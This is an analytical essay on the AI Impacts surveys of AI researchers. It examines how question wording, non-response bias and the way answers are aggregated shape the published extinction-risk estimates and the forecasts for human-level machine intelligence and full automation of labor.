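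Pooling the answers hides how the questions were worded. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on AI researchers' warnings, attributed the pooled mean of 18%, median of 10% and 1,489 answers to a single question about extinction or lasting, severe weakening of humanity. The error matters little here because the pooled mean is almost the same as the mean for the general variant.

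Comparing answers to different questions would be more misleading. In 2023, one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance on the question about five outcomes, a figure VentureBeat quoted. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 26% did on the pooled variants. Comparing these two figures would suggest that the share of very worried researchers more than doubled in 14 months. On the general variant in 2023, the middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 points. The bottom of that range was between zero and the median of 5%, so the top was between 19% and 24%. A quarter of respondents were therefore already at or above that level in 2023, and there is no sign of a dramatic change.

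### Assumed premises and missing mechanisms

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

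He is right about the question on five outcomes. Its 38% is the share of people who gave at least 10% on the condition that HLMI exists, and a report that leaves out the condition overstates what they said. But the three variants don't assume that HLMI exists, so a respondent who considered HLMI impossible and other AI harmless could answer 0. The question with the assumption also produced the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption can't explain why the survey's numbers are high. The survey could also have produced a reassuring result, since the median would have been 0% if most people had answered 0%.

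Dietterich's wider complaint is that the survey asks how much people should worry, when society needs careful analysis of each risk. He doubts that most respondents carry out any such analysis, and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. Grace hardly disputes this. In the FAQ she calls the answers "rough estimates" and says that the right response is often more dedicated analysis, rather than acting on the exact figures. She defends the survey because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even uncertain guesses show that this is false. Grace also argues that policymakers have to bet on some view of the future, whether or not a good model exists. She answers the charge of a one-sided perspective by noting that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction.

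Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism, and that it was unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He also thinks such vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. She didn't want the topic to push out every other subject, but thought it deserved "at least one survey".

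The objection about the missing mechanism is a good one, because two people who both answer 5% may have entirely different events in mind, and combining their answers produces a number that doesn't refer to any particular event. The 2023 variants partly address this, since one names a rough mechanism and another sets a date. However, if van Erven expects more specific questions to produce lower estimates, the results offer him little support. The variant with a mechanism got the highest estimates, and Tversky and Koehler would expect a more detailed story to raise them further.

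Grace concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents meant. AI Impacts had added disempowerment to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. But she notes that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may make people think of different causes, which would make "risk of extinction" a worse abbreviation than it seems.

In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues interpret the answers more confidently. They point out that the estimates for "extremely bad" were close to those for the three variants, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined therefore involved extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians are close, but three of the four are exactly 5%, a number people choose for many kinds of unlikely events, and the means are far apart. Even if the inference were sound, it couldn't separate extinction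 from disempowerment, because every variant joins them with "or".

### When nobody mentions extinction first

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open-ended question about their concerns. According to Portfolio, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. This seems to refute the claim about extinction that "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance".

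The survey was 53% larger than the 2023 AI Impacts round, but its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. These figures come from the AI Impacts FAQ, in which Grace defends her survey against a competing one. She adds that O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and don't appear to report trying to measure non-response bias. A 4% response rate would mean that roughly 100,000 invitations were sent to get more than 4,000 responses. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure of 3%, but the two results would be compatible even if both surveys had been perfect.

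A researcher could think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy or disempower humanity, and also be certain that deepfakes are already damaging elections. If asked for the probability of extinction, she would answer 10% and be counted in the half of respondents behind the AI Impacts headline. If asked what concerns her most, she would say deepfakes and be counted in the 97%. Her answers are consistent, because the first estimates how likely an outcome is and the second names the problem she puts first.

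AI Impacts' own respondents, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 10%, answered in much the same way when asked about concern instead of probability. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% of them considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer had this level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%) or AI that causes a catastrophe (43%).

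The difference between 43% and 3% comes at least partly from the form of the question. On a list, a respondent can rate every item as a serious concern, and many did. In 2023, each of the eleven scenarios worried more than 30% of the people who rated it. When a question asks for one main concern, the shares for all concerns can't add up to more than 100%. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind without a prompt, and extinction is less familiar to most researchers than bias or misinformation. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

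The 3% figure helps correct the misreading of the AI Impacts results that half of the field is preoccupied with extinction. It would be just as wrong to report that 97% of AI researchers aren't worried about it, since people who name another problem first may still consider extinction a serious risk.

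## What a 10 to 15 percent response rate can and cannot hide

The differences between question variants describe only the people who answered. In 2023, 85% of the researchers who received AI Impacts' email did not answer, and in 2024 about 90% did not. Non-response bias could therefore distort the published figures, even if the surveyors worded the questions carefully. Nobody knows what the researchers who didn't answer think, but it is possible to calculate how large the error could be, and several teams have looked for signs of it.

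### The size of the possible error

Let *r* be the response rate, *R* the share of respondents who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and *N* the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The true share *T* among everyone contacted is a weighted average of the two:

*T* = *r* × *R* + (1 − *r*) × *N*

The bias is the reported share minus the true one:

*R* − *T* = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

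The same formula works for means, but not for medians.

At a response rate of 15%, the bias is 85% of the gap between respondents and non-respondents. Suppose that 45% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of non-respondents would. The gap is 25 points, and the bias is about 21. The true share is 0.15 × 45% + 0.85 × 20%, or about 24%, so fewer than one in four researchers would hold the view attributed to "nearly half of researchers".

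If we assume nothing about the non-respondents, the limits on the true share are very wide. It is about 7% (0.15 × 45%) if none of them would have given at least 10%, and about 92% if all of them would have. At a response rate of 60%, the same 45% would leave a range from 27% to 67%. The roughly 15,700 non-respondents surely don't all hold the same view, so the true share is certainly well inside these limits, but we can't tell where from the survey answers alone.

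### Why the response rate is a poor guide to bias

A more useful way to judge the 24% example is to ask how people would have to behave to produce it. Researchers who would give at least 10%, called "worried" here for short, would have to respond at a rate of about 28%, and everyone else at about 11%. Worried researchers would therefore be 2.6 times as likely to respond. If *k* stands for this ratio, the true share follows from

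*T* / (1 − *T*) = (*R* / (1 − *R*)) / *k*

On the general variant in 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. The true share then depends on *k* as follows.

| How likely worried researchers were to respond, compared with others | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 47% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 37% |
| Twice as likely | 31% |
| Three times as likely | 23% |

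The overall response rate doesn't appear in this formula. If worried people were twice as likely as others to respond, surveys with 15% and 45% response rates would be equally wrong. A high rate helps mainly because it limits how much response rates can differ between groups. When 90% of people respond, no large group can be twice as likely to respond as another.

In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled 59 studies that had some way of checking how non-respondents differed from respondents. The response rate was a poor predictor of bias, which varied a lot between questions within the same survey. A survey can therefore be accurate about when experts expect some technology and wrong about how much they fear it.

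AI Impacts defends its response rate partly by arguing that it is normal. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, and about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They add that specialised groups such as scientists often respond less. Other surveys in the field have had lower response rates, including O'Donovan and colleagues' (4%) and a 2022 survey of computational linguists (5%, or 327 people out of a target population of 6,323). These comparisons are a fair answer to anyone who calls 15% unusually low, but they have little bearing on accuracy, because a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias and a low rate doesn't necessarily create one.

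### Most non-respondents never saw a question

The better defence is a set of checks AI Impacts made in 2023. The most informative one looked at when people decided not to take part. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. About 15,200 others, or 97% of all non-respondents, never opened it. They can't have been put off by questions about extinction they hadn't read, and the invitation didn't mention risk.

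The 492 people who opened the survey and left could have affected the results somewhat. In the worst case, none of them would have given at least 10%, and the share among everyone who opened the survey would be 40% instead of 47%. But AI Impacts points out that they could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it.

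The invitation emails were vague, but they named some of the surveyors and their institutions and linked to results from earlier rounds, which had been widely reported. Researchers who worry about AI might recognise the project and be glad to help, while sceptics might delete the email. But Grace reports in the FAQ for AI Impacts that only four people mentioned her name in their written comments in 2024. She also notes that in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

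In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation. Some versions mentioned Oxford, some AI Impacts, and some the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of which worked on dangers from advanced AI. Some had no logo. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says that this was not a careful experiment, and it measured only how many people responded. A logo that attracted fifty worried researchers and drove away fifty sceptics would leave the response rate unchanged but skew the answers. To test for that, she would have to compare the answers from each version.

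### What payment and completion can show

The survey took a median of about 16 minutes and paid $50, which gave people a reason to respond even if they had no interest in the subject. The surveyors also announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders. In the pilot, the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. Payment probably made the respondents more typical, but it can't have worked equally well on everyone, because $50 means less to a senior researcher at a technology company than to a doctoral student, and in some countries the payment service allowed only a donation to charity.

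AI Impacts treats the 95% completion rate in 2023 as evidence that not many researchers avoided the survey because they disliked its subject. If many had, others should have started the survey without knowing its subject and quit at the extinction questions, but hardly anyone did. The argument is reasonable, but paying respondents weakens it, because those who found the questions silly still had a reason to finish.

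The argument doesn't apply to the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished. If the missing 27% had all been unworried, the share behind the "half of AI researchers" claim would have been about 37%. This is a worst case, since people also quit surveys because they are bored or busy. Still, the 2022 figure is clearly less secure than the 2023 ones.

### Which groups responded less

For the 2023 round, the surveyors looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people who worked in industry were 61% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of it.

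These differences affect the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Women, who expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, made up about 10% of the pool but roughly 7% of respondents. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points on some question, correcting women's three-point shortfall would change the overall result by only 0.6 points.

The shortage of people with Asian degrees probably made the results less alarming, because their median on the extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for people with degrees from Europe or North America. Respondents from industry and academia both had a median of 5%, but groups with the same median can still have quite different shares of worried people.

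Demographic checks also can't show whether people with certain opinions were more likely to respond than others in the same group. If worried women and men both respond more often than unworried ones, the survey could have the right proportion of women and still overstate worry. The surveyors looked for this problem more directly by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

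Only 10.3% said "a great deal", the answer expected from people who work on AI safety. Even if everyone in this group gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the share on the general variant from 47% to about 41%. An excess of safety researchers could therefore have inflated the result, but could not account for most of it.

AI Impacts also separated out the people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", Grace and colleagues report a median of 9%. (Their paper also has a table in which 71% of the second group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That figure must be a mistake, because another table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%.)

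The 5% median among respondents with little interest in the subject is the best evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the headline result. But these respondents still spent a quarter of an hour on the survey, and people with equally little interest who skipped it may think differently. About two in five respondents said they had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal. If far fewer non-respondents had, the survey gave too much weight to a group with higher estimates.

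### How small a gap would change a median

Grace concludes that it is "highly implausible" that people strongly motivated by concern about AI produced the 5% median, and she is probably right. But a much milder tendency for concerned people to respond could have the same effect, and the published figures show how small that tendency could be.

On the question about five outcomes, 57.8% of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. The median for everyone contacted would be below 5% only if fewer than half of them would answer that way. With a 15% response rate, this would happen if the share among non-respondents were below 48.6%, about nine points lower than among respondents. People who would answer 5% or more would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. The surveyors found that response rates differed by roughly that much between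 demographic groups, so a similar difference between opinion groups would not be extraordinary. The median would then drop to the next number that people commonly choose, perhaps 2% or 3%.

The 2024 median of 10% is far more fragile. The response rate was 10%, and about 51% of the answers to the three pooled variants were 10% or more. If the share who would answer 10% or more were little more than one percentage point lower among non-respondents, the pooled median for everyone contacted would fall below 10%. No survey with a 10% response rate can exclude a gap that small. Such a gap could make "the median doubled to 10%" untrue of everyone contacted, though "around half" would still be accurate.

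### Researchers who refuse and researchers nobody invites

Margaret Mitchell, who works on AI ethics at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she doesn't respond to strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspected that people with fewer emails or a stronger wish to be heard would be more likely to respond, and that many respondents would be junior. The low response rate among highly cited authors supports her suspicion.

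It is less clear whether this affected the results. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about the same as the 57.8% of all respondents. But the share was 51% among those with ten or more years in their field, and 48% among those with twenty or more. If the group with twenty or more years made up ten percentage points more of the pool than of the respondents, correcting for that would lower the overall share by about one point. Mitchell's complaint is well founded, but on this evidence the problem could have caused only a small error.

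Thomas Dietterich's refusal is more troubling because he declined over the questions themselves. His case shows that scepticism about extinction can keep a researcher out of the survey, and this link between opinion and participation produces bias. One case can't show how common this is. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could quickly explain why, and twelve did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

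From this, AI Impacts suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the share is that high. Two out of twelve would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 48% even if the twelve were a random sample, which they were not. Still, her conclusion that the effect would be small holds if the 10% is roughly right. If a tenth of non-respondents in 2023 refused because they were unworried, and the rest had the same views as respondents, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 47% to 43%.

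The survey's six venues don't include the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT, whose authors often care more about present harms than about extinction. The 2024 round probably also underweights the leading AI companies. A higher response rate would not fix either gap, because the missing people were never invited. The two gaps may bias the extinction estimates in opposite directions, though the survey can't settle this. Including more ethics researchers would probably lower the estimates, while the public warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026 suggest that including more people from such companies might raise them.

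### What surveyors learned about people who did not answer

An earlier survey shows how much uneven participation can matter when the surveyors are well known to some of the people they invite. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They put their names on the invitation and said the results would appear in Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the other two were members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

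| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% (72 of 111) | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% (43 of 88) | 18% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29% (29 of 100) | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 10% (26 of 250) | 6% |
| All | 31% (170 of 549) | 18% |

Response rates were higher in the groups that were more worried. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence received only 20% of the invitations but gave 42% of the responses. If each group is weighted by the number of people invited, the overall mean falls from 18% to about 12%. This corrects only for differences between groups, and the people who didn't respond may also have differed from those who did within each group. The survey's overall response rate of 31% was twice that of the 2023 AI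 Impacts survey, but its results were probably more biased.

Müller and Bostrom knew that skeptics might not respond. Their letter asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, answered, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to take part, but only three did.

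The two cited authors expected human-level AI sooner than their group had on average. The philosophy participant expected it earlier than that group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found "no support" for the worry that non-respondents expected it later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for them to be confident. The follow-up was an even weaker check on estimates of danger, because they compared only the dates. It also had a non-response problem, since 25 of the 28 people still did not answer, and the three who eventually did may have been the least opposed to taking part.

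Later teams compared the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents, which requires no cooperation from either group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* includes such a comparison for the 2016 survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) include another in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports on the 2019 survey, in which 20% of the authors contacted took part. They measure academic standing by h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

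| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents and non-respondents compared | 406 and 399 | 524 and 446 | 369 and 589 |
| Women | 5.4% of respondents, 10.0% of non-respondents | No clear difference | 66% as common among respondents |
| Academic standing | 2,741 citations on average, against 4,528 | Mean h-index of 14.4, against 19.7 | Authors with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the average rate |
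| Workplace | No comparison | 80% in academia, against 68% | Industry staff 61% as common among respondents |

Less established researchers were more likely to respond to all three surveys, and academics were more likely to respond to the two that compared workplaces. In 2019, a third of respondents were still doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias" in this, and the 2016 paper calls its differences small, although its non-respondents had 65% more citations on average. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* words its conclusion more carefully. Its comparison can rule out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, but not from others, such as opinions about extinction, which do not appear on researchers' personal websites.

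Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 people who had responded in 2016, and 84 responded again. Surveyors rarely know what non-respondents think, but here they had the non-respondents' answers from three years earlier. If opinion strongly affects participation, the 84 should have given noticeably different answers in 2016 from those who didn't respond again.

Worried researchers do not seem to have been more willing than others to take the survey again. The surveyors scored each person's expectations for advanced AI from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). The 68 people who answered this question in both surveys had an average score of 0.48 in 2016, compared with 0.52 for all the 2016 respondents. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. However, the test is small, and it includes only people who had agreed to take part once, so it would have left out someone like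 Dreyfus or Dietterich.

To reach such people, Grace suggests in the FAQ for AI Impacts that the surveyors could pay some researchers much more than $50 and measure the effect. Suppose that a larger payment to a random group raised the response rate from 15% to 30%, and that the share at 10% or more fell from 47% to 40%. The extra respondents' share would be

(0.30 × 40% − 0.15 × 47%) / (0.30 − 0.15) = 33%

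A drop in the share below 47% would be direct evidence that reluctant researchers are less worried than willing ones. If the share stayed at 47%, the critics' case would be much harder to make, even though 70% of the group would still not have answered.

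## Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities: dates that move by decades

Even if every researcher answered, the date when they expect AI to outperform people would depend on how surveyors asked for it. Differences in the wording of AI Impacts' questions have moved that date by as much as a century, while the wording of the extinction question moved the mean answer by a few percentage points.

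### Two descriptions of nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks some respondents when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others when they expect **full automation of labor (FAOL)**. The two groups in 2023 read different questions:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each one "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" |
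| What to ignore | Aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, as for a jury member | The same, for occupations |
| What to predict | "feasibility, not adoption" | "feasibility, not adoption" |
| Assumption about science | It continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions just before | None about occupations | Dates for four named occupations and for one of the last to be automated |
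| Answers analysed | 1,714 | 774 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, including the task of combining the others. Once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, FAOL must therefore have arrived too. If anything, FAOL should come first, because it doesn't require machines to do tasks that belong to no occupation.

Respondents put the two events in the opposite order in every round. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance, from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for the fourth:

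| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some sources give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. AI Impacts published that date first, and it moved by a year after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.)

The gap is much smaller for a 10% chance. In 2023 the forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL.

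### What could explain the gap

The survey software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held the same views. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap", but they point to several differences between the questions.

Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars, disasters or bans that would delay automation. This probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the FAOL respondents were very pessimistic. The HLMI forecast was 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047, so it was presumably around 30% for 2037, compared with 10% for FAOL. The FAOL respondents would have had to expect disruption to prevent or delay two thirds of the successes otherwise expected within 14 years.

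The FAOL respondents also first gave dates for particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. The FAOL answers could therefore be the more careful ones, since people who consider "every task" in the abstract may overlook the difficult cases.

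Some of the gap appears in answers about a single job, before respondents reach the question about all occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years. Those in this group who were asked about occupations expected automating the job of AI researcher to take 109 years, and all occupations 104. Among people with North American degrees, the figures were 74 years for HLMI, 124 for AI researchers and 169 for all occupations. These groups were small, as only 97 people in total answered the question about all occupations that year. But researchers seem to find it hard to imagine machines replacing them, and seem not to think of their own job when they read "every task".

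Grace and colleagues suggest two possible misreadings in their preprint, based on testing the questions. One is that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The answers about the last job to be automated offer little support for this. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts (39). If people had seen physical work as the main obstacle, one would expect more of them to have named plumbers and electricians.

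The other misreading is that FAOL requires companies to adopt the machines, although the surveyors told respondents to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the policy research organization RAND, says that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". (Language models drafted most of that text, and RAND's researchers checked it.) This misreading would explain the gap, because new technology often takes decades to spread.

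### An experiment that would separate the causes

The questions differ in the word "tasks" or "occupations", the assumption about science, and the questions about particular jobs. Because all three change together, the existing answers can't show which one matters.

The surveyors could vary the three differences independently. With two options for each, the question has eight possible versions, and the 2023 round used only two of them. If the 2,488 people who answered in 2023 had been spread evenly across all eight, each version would have had about 311 answers. The surveyors could then measure the effect of the assumption about science by comparing the four versions that include it with the four that don't, with about 1,244 people in each group. They could use the same answers to measure the effects of the other two differences.

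If adding the assumption to the FAOL question brought its date much closer to the HLMI date, fear of disruption would explain much of the gap. If only the change from "tasks" to "occupations" mattered, respondents would have to be interpreting the two words differently. The surveyors could then ask respondents whether they had pictured physical work or widespread use. They could also show both definitions to the same people and ask anyone who still gave dates decades apart to explain why.

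This would reveal what respondents mean by their answers, but not which date is more accurate. Grace and colleagues tried to estimate the date a third way, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, they call this a very rough estimate, because no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. A few very successful methods might be enough, even if areas built around other methods were still far from human level.

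### Asking for a probability or for a year

The HLMI date combines answers to two forms of the question. In the **fixed-years framing**, the surveyors name a number of years and respondents estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible by then. In the **fixed-probabilities framing**, the surveyors name a probability and respondents estimate how many years it will be until HLMI has that probability of being feasible.

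| Framing, 2023 | What the surveyors gave | People | Wait until a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10, 20 and 40 years | 837 | 34 years (2057) |
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | 875 | 17 years (2040) |

A consistent person would give matching answers to both forms of the question. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should say "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the two forms logically equivalent, but reports that they produced different answers to every question about dates in 2016, and also in pilot studies.

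One possible reason is that skeptics can easily express doubt on both forms, but in different ways. A skeptic in the fixed-years group can answer 5% for all three years. One in the fixed-probabilities group has to name a year by which HLMI will be 90% likely, and may pick one that sounds distant but is still within a century or so. Respondents could also write "never", which the surveyors recorded in 2023 as 100 million years.

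### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how the surveyors turn these answers into one forecast by fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Both steps require judgment calls.

For the first step, AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and rise towards 100%. The probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

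*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k* − 1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, taken from 0 to *t*/*θ*

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total 100%.

Suppose that Anna, an invented respondent in the fixed-probabilities group, answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The surveyors look for the *k* and *θ* that make the following sum as small as possible:

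(*F*(5) − 0.10)² + (*F*(20) − 0.50)² + (*F*(50) − 0.90)²

The best fit has *k* ≈ 1.6 and *θ* ≈ 15.5 and comes within one percentage point of all three answers. The curve also gives probabilities for years Anna never considered, such as 24% after 10 years.

Ben is in the fixed-years group and answers 5% for 10 years, 15% for 20 years and 40% for 40 years. The gamma curve that best fits his answers has *k* ≈ 2 and *θ* ≈ 29, and reaches 50% after about 49 years. That date depends on the assumption that his beliefs follow a gamma curve, because the surveyors didn't ask him about anything beyond 40 years.

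This assumption matters more for FAOL. The fixed-years questions about occupations stop at 50 years, but the combined 2023 forecast reaches 50% only after 93 years. The date of 2116 therefore depends partly on how the curves for about half of the respondents continue for more than four decades beyond the last year they were asked about.

### A date that neither group gave

To combine the curves, the surveyors average everyone's probabilities for each year. With only Anna and Ben, the calculation looks like this:

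| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 50% | 15% | 33% |
| 31 | 71% | 29% | 50% |
| 49 | 89% | 50% | 70% |

The combined forecast gives a 50% chance within 31 years, though Anna's own date is 20 years away and Ben's is 49. It also differs from the average of their dates, which is about 35 years.

The same thing happened with the real answers. The curve reached 50% in 2040 for the fixed-probabilities group, in 2057 for the fixed-years group, and in 2047 for the two combined. If the surveyors had used only one form, the headline date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later. They use both because, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* explains, earlier research gives no clear guidance on which is more accurate. Using both is reasonable, but it makes the 2047 date depend partly on the decision to give each form to half of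 the respondents.

The year 2047 is the median of the averaged curve, and a few people with very late dates can affect it differently from a median of individual answers. The RAND report calls it the "median estimate", which is also misleading because it suggests that half of the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the date

Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. This is less than the 17 years between the two framings, and far less than the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. It may seem odd to take the 13 years seriously when a change of wording has a larger effect, but the wording was the same in both rounds. If it adds *b* years to everyone's answer, then

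change in reported date = (opinion in 2023 + *b*) − (opinion in 2022 + *b*) = change in opinion

The unknown *b* cancels out. It doesn't cancel in a single date, which is why 2047 on its own is harder to interpret.

Grace and colleagues checked the shift using only the fixed-probabilities answers, so the mix of framings couldn't have caused it. After they excluded the most extreme answers, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter than in 2022, plus or minus about 5 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, plus or minus about 25. They also note that even the fixed-years group's 34-year wait was shorter than the combined wait in 2022.

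The size of the shift still depends on the question. AI Impacts summarised it as a drop of one to five decades, because the HLMI date moved by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. But the two questions agree much better if the change is measured as a percentage of the wait:

| Rounds | Wait for HLMI | Change | Wait for FAOL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 45 to 38 years | −16% | 122 to 142 years | +16% |
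| 2022 to 2023 | 38 to 24 years | −37% | 142 to 93 years | −35% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 24 to 18 years | −25% | 93 to 74 years | −20% |

This is the expected result if the wording multiplies the wait instead of adding a fixed number of years. "The expected wait fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023" is then a more robust statement than "the date moved by 13 years", because it holds for both questions.

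The first row shows why not every trend is reliable. From 2016 to 2022 the two waits moved in opposite directions, so a journalist could have reported that researchers had become more or less confident about rapid progress, depending on which wait they cited. Chance may explain the disagreement, since the FAOL figures were based on only 97 and 202 people.

The argument also requires the surveyors to ask similar people each time. They added four venues in 2023, but forecasts from respondents at the old and new venues differed by only about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL, much less than the shifts between surveys.

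Finally, the effect of the wording has to stay the same between rounds, and it may not have. A regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* implies that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the expected wait for HLMI by about 30% in 2016. In 2023, that form halved the wait. The two figures come from different calculations, so they are weak evidence of a change. ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, may also have changed what researchers imagine when they read the same description of machines that can do every task.

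### Which date gets quoted

Journalists and policy analysts usually lead with HLMI. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* used that date, rounded to 20 years, in its headline and mentioned FAOL only later. Portfolio's coverage of the 2024 round also led with HLMI, but added that the date for all occupations was 56 years later and that the surveyors couldn't fully explain the gap. Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract.

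The RAND report opens its summary with 2047, followed by 2116. In a footnote, it warns that these dates are 69 years apart and that framing can shift estimates by another 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years in the 2023 results. Policymakers who read the footnote have reason to treat both dates with caution.

But a later chapter of the report defines HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey and sets a much lower bar. A reader who relied on it would think the 2047 forecast was for machines as good as a typical worker at most jobs, when respondents were estimating when machines would outperform all human workers at every task.

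## Percentages against one-in-X odds in the Forecasting Research Institute's study

When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed how it asked members of the public about extinction, their median answer fell by a factor of 750,000. No wording change in the AI Impacts survey had nearly as large an effect.

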